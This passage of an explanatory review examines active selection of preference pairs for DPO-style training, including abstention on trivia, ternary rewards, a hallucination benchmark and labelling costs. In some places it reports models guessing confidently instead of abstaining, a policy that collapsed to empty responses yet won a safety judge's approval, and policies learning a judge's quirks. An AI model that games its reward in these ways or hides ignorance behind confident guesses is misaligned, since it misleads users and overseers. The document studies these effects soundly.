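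The judge could also be an obstacle. In the general instructions that Mehta and colleagues print for comparing responses, the criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and detail, with no mention of abstaining. A judge with instructions like these might rate a confident wrong answer above a blank one. If GPT-4o-mini did so during training, even pairs with an empty response would have trained the policy to guess.

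The online and offline experiments also used different models and selection rules, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference in null rates. Mehta and colleagues describe their language-model results as noisy and say they lacked the resources to run many random seeds. The models were small, and all date from 2023 or earlier. Because the experiment used one trivia dataset and found a modest effect, it is only suggestive evidence that active selection can encourage useful abstention.

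### Does dropout variance track knowledge?

AE-DPO can select useful questions only if its uncertainty estimates reflect what the model has learned. Mehta and colleagues checked this on 20,560 test clues, using the model after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. For each clue's correct answer, wrong answer and empty response, they calculated the variance of each token's log-probability under dropout and added up the variances.

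| Response scored | When the model chose to answer | When the model chose to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | High variance | High variance |
| Correct answer | Lower than for the wrong answer | High variance |
| Empty response | Low variance | Lower still |

When the model answered, dropout variance was lower for the correct answer than for the wrong one, but when it abstained, the variance was high even for the correct answer. One would expect this pattern if dropout variance reflects knowledge. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the variance is at least correlated with the model's knowledge, and call for much more study.

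A simpler explanation could produce much of the same pattern. Dropout changes a token's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability. If the logit varies with a small standard deviation $s$ and the other logits stay fixed, the standard deviation of the log-probability is about

$$(1-p)\,s,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. With $s = 0.2$, this is 0.02 for a token with a 90% probability and 0.18 for one with a 10% probability. The less likely token appears nine times as uncertain, although dropout disturbs both logits equally. The misprinted formula for the standard deviation would exaggerate this effect if the code has the same error.

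When the model knows a fact, it likely assigns the correct answer a higher probability than wrong ones, and this alone would give the correct answer a lower variance. The empty response has a further advantage because its variance covers only one token, while a full answer's often covers several. Comparing answers of the same length and probability would show whether dropout adds any information. If it doesn't, a single run of the model would provide the same signal with less computation.

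The check also used wrong answers that were plausible according to GPT-3.5, whereas abstention depends on detecting the policy's own wrong answers. Those are the answers to which the policy assigns the highest probability, and they may have low variances. For example, if a policy assigns high probability to the wrong inventor of the telescope, dropout might not reveal the error.

The check also does not show that AE-DPO worked because of these variances. It covers the model before any selection, while AE-DPO recalculates its estimates as the policy changes. A direct test would shuffle the uncertainty estimates among clues, keeping the mix of pairs the same, and repeat the training. If abstention on likely errors rose just as much, the estimates could not be the cause.

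### Rewarding abstention directly

Another way to teach abstention is to reward it more than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) does this with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same question. Its ternary reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, whereas a binary reward treats abstentions and wrong answers alike.

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a question, of which two are correct, two are abstentions and four are wrong. GRPO gives them these advantages:

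| Reward | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Ternary | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

With the binary reward, training makes abstentions less likely whenever the group contains a correct answer. If it contains none, all the advantages are zero, so no group makes abstaining more likely. This explains why, in the experiments *TruthRL* reports, the binary reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing, while the ternary reward kept it at a meaningful level. In groups that contained both abstentions and correct answers, the ternary reward made abstention less common over time, as it should when the policy can find the answer.

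The ternary reward also sets the confidence threshold that the *Jeopardy!* ranking leaves open. An abstention has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group, and a negative one in the opposite case. Training therefore favours abstaining on questions that the policy gets right less than half the time it answers. A developer who wants a more cautious model can increase the penalty for wrong answers. A reward of −3 for a wrong answer would raise the threshold from 50% to 75%.

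*TruthRL* shows that a policy can learn to abstain through online training on its own responses. The policy still has to abstain occasionally for the reward to have any effect. If it abstains 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight contain an abstention, compared with 4% of pairs. Larger groups thus reduce the shortage of abstentions that Mehta and colleagues describe, and the fixed reward removes the risk that a judge will prefer a wrong answer to a blank one.

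### How often models guess

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests factual knowledge in many fields, provides a widely used measure of guessing. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it does not answer correctly. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. In its launch article, the firm Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. All but three of the models it tested at launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one on difficult questions.

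The hallucination rate is roughly 100% minus the null rate on likely errors, but it is measured without forcing the model to answer. Every abstention therefore counts as a question the model does not know, even if it would have guessed correctly. The policy in the earlier example gave 595 wrong answers and abstained 111 times, so its hallucination rate would be 84%. Its index, which runs from −100 to 100, would be −30.

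On one Artificial Analysis results page, two versions of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 17% and 22%, followed by MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 25%. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%.

A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. GPT-5.5 knew the most facts but was not among the three models with the lowest rates, so the most knowledgeable model is not necessarily the most cautious about what it does not know. The policies in the *Jeopardy!* experiments still guessed on more than four fifths of the questions they would get wrong, and the 17% rate shows that models can abstain much more often. The rates do not indicate which training methods the companies used, so they are not evidence for or against active selection.

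No independent group appears to have repeated the active-selection experiment on trivia. Later tests of selection rules, such as those by Muldrew and colleagues and by Singhal and colleagues, used film reviews, summaries and chat prompts. A repeat could combine active selection with a ternary reward, for example by choosing questions that the policy sometimes abstains on and sometimes answers wrongly. If a baseline with randomly chosen questions used the same reward, any difference in null rates would come from the choice of questions.

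## Results on preference datasets, and what selection costs

Most preference data concern requests for which raters have to weigh several qualities, unlike trivia questions, whose answers are right or wrong. Researchers disagree about whether active selection helps on these requests. Mehta and colleagues report that active selection beat random selection on three datasets, and Ji and colleagues roughly matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels or fewer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared the two kinds of selection in 27 settings, and random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of them.

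### The usual datasets

Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset (HH) contains reasonable requests, which the assistant should help with, and requests for something harmful, where it should avoid doing harm. A policy can improve on one kind of prompt by getting worse on the other. Language models wrote all the responses, and people chose between them.

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) consists of Reddit posts in 18 subject categories and human-written comments on them. Readers' votes determine which of two comments counts as preferred. SHP covers a broader range of text than HH but lacks the conflict between helping and avoiding harm. UltraFeedback contains general instructions and responses from several models, and GPT-4 rated the responses.

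Experiments can use the same dataset offline or online. In an offline test, the learner picks stored pairs and then receives their stored labels. An online test uses only the dataset's prompts. The policy writes new responses and usually another model labels them, so a result "on HH" may involve no human choices.

### Gains for AE-Borda-DPO

Mehta and colleagues tested AE-Borda-DPO online on HH, SHP and their own Haikus dataset, which has 28,000 prompts asking for haikus with particular details. They trained GPT-2 on all three datasets, Pythia-2.8B on HH, and Llama 3 8B on SHP and Haikus. As in the online trivia experiments, GPT-4o-mini labelled the pairs and GPT-4o judged the trained policies.

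They report that AE-Borda-DPO consistently outperformed random selection, especially late in training. They put the gain at over 13% relative to the baselines, but don't link the figure to a particular model or dataset. If random selection had a win rate of 60%, a 13% gain could mean 68% or 73%, depending on whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Like the trivia results, these were noisy and came from few random seeds. The consistent direction of the results across six combinations of model and dataset is better evidence than the 13% figure.

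The comparison does not show which part of the method helped. AE-Borda-DPO selects the prompts and one response in each pair, while the baseline picks everything at random. Unlike the earlier kernel experiment, the language-model experiments had no control that selected only the responses.

Offline tests on HH and SHP compared the same four training methods as the offline trivia experiment. GPT-3.5 judged each policy's responses against the preferred ones in the dataset. AE-DPO did best late in training, but the results were again very noisy.

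Some of that noise may come from the judge. When Muldrew and colleagues had models judge 50 pairs twice, GPT-4 gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 60%. A judge that gives its more likely verdict with probability $q$ agrees with itself with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 60% agreement corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.72. If the less likely verdicts are random errors, a true 10-point difference in win rate would be measured as about 4.5 points. Random errors of this kind tend to shrink differences rather than create them, which makes small differences harder to tell from chance.

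### Half the labels with ADPO

For pairs with a large margin, ADPO replaces the rater's label with the policy's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. In the version published in 2025, Ji and colleagues trained Zephyr-Beta, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They also tested APL and AE-DPO. The benchmark column averages scores on ARC and HellaSwag, which test commonsense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. GPT-4 models judged the two chat tests.

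| Method | Labels | Benchmark average | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 59.8 | 6.39 | 4.6% |
| DPO | 62,000 | 62.8 | 7.41 | 13.6% |
| APL | 30,000 | 62.9 | 6.80 | 10.1% |
| AE-DPO | 28,000 | 63.3 | 6.64 | 11.9% |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.9 | 7.20 | 12.7% |

ADPO used about a quarter of the labels, yet came close to DPO on the chat tests and beat it on the benchmarks. More than three quarters of its benchmark lead came from TruthfulQA. On a second model, Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO used 3,652 of 6,751 labels and did at least as well as DPO in all three columns. APL and AE-DPO did clearly worse than DPO on the chat tests with Zephyr-Beta, though with fewer than half the labels.

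Choosing which pairs to label seems to explain little of ADPO's success. When Ji and colleagues left out the pseudo-labels and trained only on the selected pairs, the benchmark average fell to 62.9 with 34,000 labels, about the same as DPO. Only about 76% of the pseudo-labels agreed with the dataset, so the policy trained on more than 10,000 labels that contradicted the dataset and still scored higher. Much of the gain may therefore come from strengthening preferences the policy already had. The main comparison lacks a useful control that would label 16,000 random pairs and use pseudo-labels for the rest.

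In an earlier version of the paper, Ji and colleagues compared ADPO with DPO stopped early, which helps to interpret the saving in labels. They trained only LoRA weights and averaged scores over six benchmarks. DPO scored 58.66 with all 62,000 labels and 58.60 with the first 35,700, while ADPO scored 59.01 with 32,000. The last 26,000 labels added almost nothing to DPO, so a method can match full DPO on this dataset with about half the labels even if it doesn't select them well. ADPO's small lead also depended on the threshold for requesting labels. Four thresholds gave averages between 58.12 and 59.01, two of them below full DPO.

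Pseudo-labels also lowered accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K in that experiment. At the lowest threshold, which used 16,000 labels, accuracy was 20.4%, compared with 27.9% before preference training and 29.7% after DPO. ADPO scored higher than DPO on ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA but lower on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The main results of the published version cover only the three benchmarks on which ADPO had scored higher.

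### Random selection against APL

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, a 2026 paper from researchers at Seoul National University and other institutions, tested APL in online DPO. The policies were Llama 3.2 (3B parameters), Qwen 3 (1.7B), Gemma (2B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B). The prompts came from the harmless and helpful parts of HH and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples in each setting.

The judges that supplied the labels were DeBERTa, a small reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, a safety reward model; and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the training pairs also compared the trained policy with the model before preference training. To detect damage that this judge might miss, the researchers measured the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks. They ran every setting with three random seeds.

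The table gives some of the win rates, with the standard deviation between seeds.

| Prompts | Judge | Policy | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen 3, 1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama 3.2, 3B | 73.7% ± 38.7 | 96.5% ± 0.3 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama 3.2, 3B | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
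| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen 3, 1.7B | 42.6% ± 22.4 | 61.5% ± 7.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, APL's improvements are negligible, but APL did worse than random selection in all six settings that used a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback with these judges, APL's win rates were between 49% and 52%, so training on its pairs hardly improved the policy.

The researchers suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. This agrees with the theory that greedy sampling works when good responses are common. This suggestion does not explain why APL did worse than random selection, but features of APL's selection rule and the experiment might.

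APL's entropy filter tends to pick prompts with long answers, regardless of how much the policy has learned about them. This is because APL estimates a prompt's entropy by adding up the negative log-probabilities of a response's tokens. If each token contributes 1 unit, a 200-token response scores 200 and a 50-token response scores 50.

The number of labels may also have limited how much selection could help. Each run took 625 steps with 64 pairs per step and used each pair for four updates, so it appears to have needed at least 10,000 labelled pairs from a pool of about 10,000 prompts. Random selection can cover most of such a pool, while APL would keep returning to the prompts it ranks highest. In Muldrew and colleagues' original experiments, APL chose at most 768 pairs from more than 20,000 prompts, so selection could make much more difference.

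The result is strong evidence against using APL by default in long online runs. It is much weaker evidence about other rules, because APL does not estimate epistemic uncertainty and the researchers tested no ensemble, gradient-based rule or rule that rewards variety. Liu and colleagues' ensemble method did better than APL, and Lin and colleagues' gradient-based rule did better than random selection. The result also does not contradict the tenfold saving reported in 2026, which came from a system with a reward-model ensemble.

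### Collapsed policies and empty responses

The best argument for APL in these experiments is its stability. On harmlessness prompts with the Beaver judge, Gemma lost an average of 9.55 points of benchmark accuracy under random selection (standard deviation 15.90) and gained 0.06 under APL (standard deviation 0.36). With three seeds, the random-selection result is consistent with two runs losing about 0.4 points each and the third losing 28.

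*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that APL may reduce variance in fragile settings. The full results give this limited support. Random selection had an average loss of more than 9 points in six of the 27 settings, and APL did in three. If each of these nine losses reflects one collapsed run and both methods collapse equally often, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about half the time. On harmlessness, random selection had three such losses and APL had none, but on UltraFeedback each had three.

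These collapses also explain APL's largest leads in win rate. APL led by more than 2 points in only six settings, the same six in which random selection lost a lot of accuracy on average. None of the large losses occurred with a GPT-5 judge. A developer worried about collapse would therefore probably gain more from a better judge, or from stopping early when benchmark scores fall, than from APL.

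A policy can collapse completely and still have a high win rate. In one run with Gemma and the Beaver judge, the researchers inspected 16 responses at several points in training. The average length was 206 characters at the start, 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300 steps, when 15 of the 16 were empty. From step 500 onwards all 16 were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response cannot cause harm, which may be why a safety reward model scored it highly. In the *Jeopardy!* experiments, by contrast, policies almost never learned to stay silent.

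Other collapsed policies still produced text. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama policy trained with DeBERTa responded with a claim about an election.

### When selection pays for itself

On an Nvidia H200 processor, a training cycle took 180.93 seconds with APL and 8.95 seconds with random selection. Each cycle included generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy. The researchers conclude that a 20-fold overhead is hard to justify, but whether the extra time matters depends on the price of a label.

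Suppose passive sampling needs $N$ labels to reach some level of performance, and each label costs $c$. Active selection needs $N/k$ labels for the same performance, and selecting each one costs an extra $s$. Active selection is cheaper when

$$\frac{N}{k}(c+s) < Nc, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < (k-1)\,c.$$

The table applies this to invented prices, with $k = 2$ and selection at $0.10 per label.

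| Source of labels | Price per label | Passive cost of 10,000 labels | Active cost of 5,000 labels | Smallest $k$ that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | $1 | $10,000 | $5,500 | 1.1 |
| Language model | $0.002 | $20 | $510 | 51 |

Active selection saves $4,500 with human labels, but with model labels it costs 25 times as much as labelling everything and would have to reduce the number of labels 51-fold to break even.

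The same conversion applies to the measured times. If a cycle labels 64 pairs and the processor rents for $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents per cycle, or 0.2 cents per label. With $1 human labels, APL would pay for itself if it avoided even 1% of them. With labels at 0.2 cents each, it would have to avoid slightly more than half. The overhead is therefore a serious objection when models do the labelling but a weak one when people do. Where random selection gives a better policy, APL would not be worthwhile even if it took no extra time.

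Muldrew and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of $k$ for APL in the cases where it helped. On Reddit summaries, the margin rule reached a 56% win rate with 256 labels, while random selection needed 512, so $k$ was about 2. On film reviews, the version with the entropy filter reached 89% with 512 labels, and random selection reached 88% with 768, so $k$ was at least about 1.5. Both estimates are uncertain because the standard errors are around one point. $k$ can also change with the target, as it did in the 2024 experiment where double Thompson sampling saved more as labels accumulated.

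The amount of computation needed for selection varies greatly between rules. On Reddit summaries, APL with its entropy filter generated 69,632 responses for each batch of 128 labels, or 544 per label. The margin rule without the filter needs 32 per label, and random selection needs two. ADPO adds almost no computation to DPO, but it still trains on every pair, so it reduces the number of labels needed but not the training time.

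The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as engineering time and the labels used to tune a threshold. With the human prices above, active selection saves $0.45 for every label that passive sampling would have needed. A fixed cost of $5,000 would exceed the savings on any project that needs fewer than about 11,000 labels under passive sampling.

Waiting for raters can take longer than computing. A learner that updates after each batch cannot choose the next pairs until the raters have finished the current ones. Collecting 16,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 250 rounds. If raters work around the clock and return each batch within an hour, collection takes more than ten days. If each batch takes a day, it takes over eight months. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that requesting human labels during training may be slower than collecting a large dataset all at once. Larger batches reduce the number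 of rounds, but the learner then selects pairs using older estimates and is more likely to choose near-duplicates.

### Simulated raters and shared judges

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that so many studies may simulate feedback because working with people directly means designing an interface, waiting for answers, and coping with feedback that varies in quality. Muldrew and colleagues needed to repeat their experiments with different datasets, models, rules and seeds, so they ruled out human raters.

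Muldrew and colleagues compared three rules on two tasks with nine seeds each, which required about 35,000 training labels. Evaluating every policy at four points on 1,024 prompts required about 221,000 more judgments. At $1 per judgment, human raters would have cost about $256,000, most of it for evaluation.

A simulated rater can make selection look more useful than it would be with people. Suppose 55% of people prefer response A to response B. One person's choice provides only about 0.007 bits of information about which response the majority prefers, while a model that always gives the majority's answer provides a full bit. Rules that select close pairs benefit most from such a consistent judge, and with human raters they might use many of their labels on pairs where people are almost evenly split. Simulators that draw each label at random, like the one Dwaracherla and colleagues used,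 avoid this problem.

Using one judge for both training and testing creates a different bias. As with Asghari and colleagues' simulated rater, a rule that speeds up learning may also teach the policy the judge's quirks sooner, which would raise its win rate. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 in both roles. Mehta and colleagues used two models in their online tests, but both came from OpenAI and may share preferences. The run with empty responses shows how far a policy's win rate can differ from its usefulness, and only a separate check could reveal that difference.

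Uneven tuning can also favour a new method. A researcher who tries four thresholds for an active rule and reports the best one should give random selection four attempts too, such as different learning rates or values of $\beta$. The choice of training algorithm can matter more than the choice of pairs, as it did in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The researcher could also give random selection the computing time that the active rule spends on selection, or more labels at the same total cost. Comparing methods at equal numbers of labels is fair only if labels are by far the largest expense.

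Stored human labels can partly replace live raters. Zhao and Jun hid the labels in a human preference dataset and revealed each one only when a rule selected its pair. Such tests use real human choices, but only on responses already in the dataset. They cannot show how people would judge new responses from a policy in training, or how raters would cope with a series of unusually difficult pairs.

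None of the language-model experiments discussed so far had people label pairs as a learner selected them. In a modest, affordable trial, a researcher could train one policy on human labels for 10,000 actively selected pairs and another on labels for 10,000 random pairs, then have new raters compare the two policies' responses. About 800 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. At $1 per judgment, the trial would cost about $21,000. Since training runs with different seeds can give widely different results, a convincing result would need several pairs of policies.
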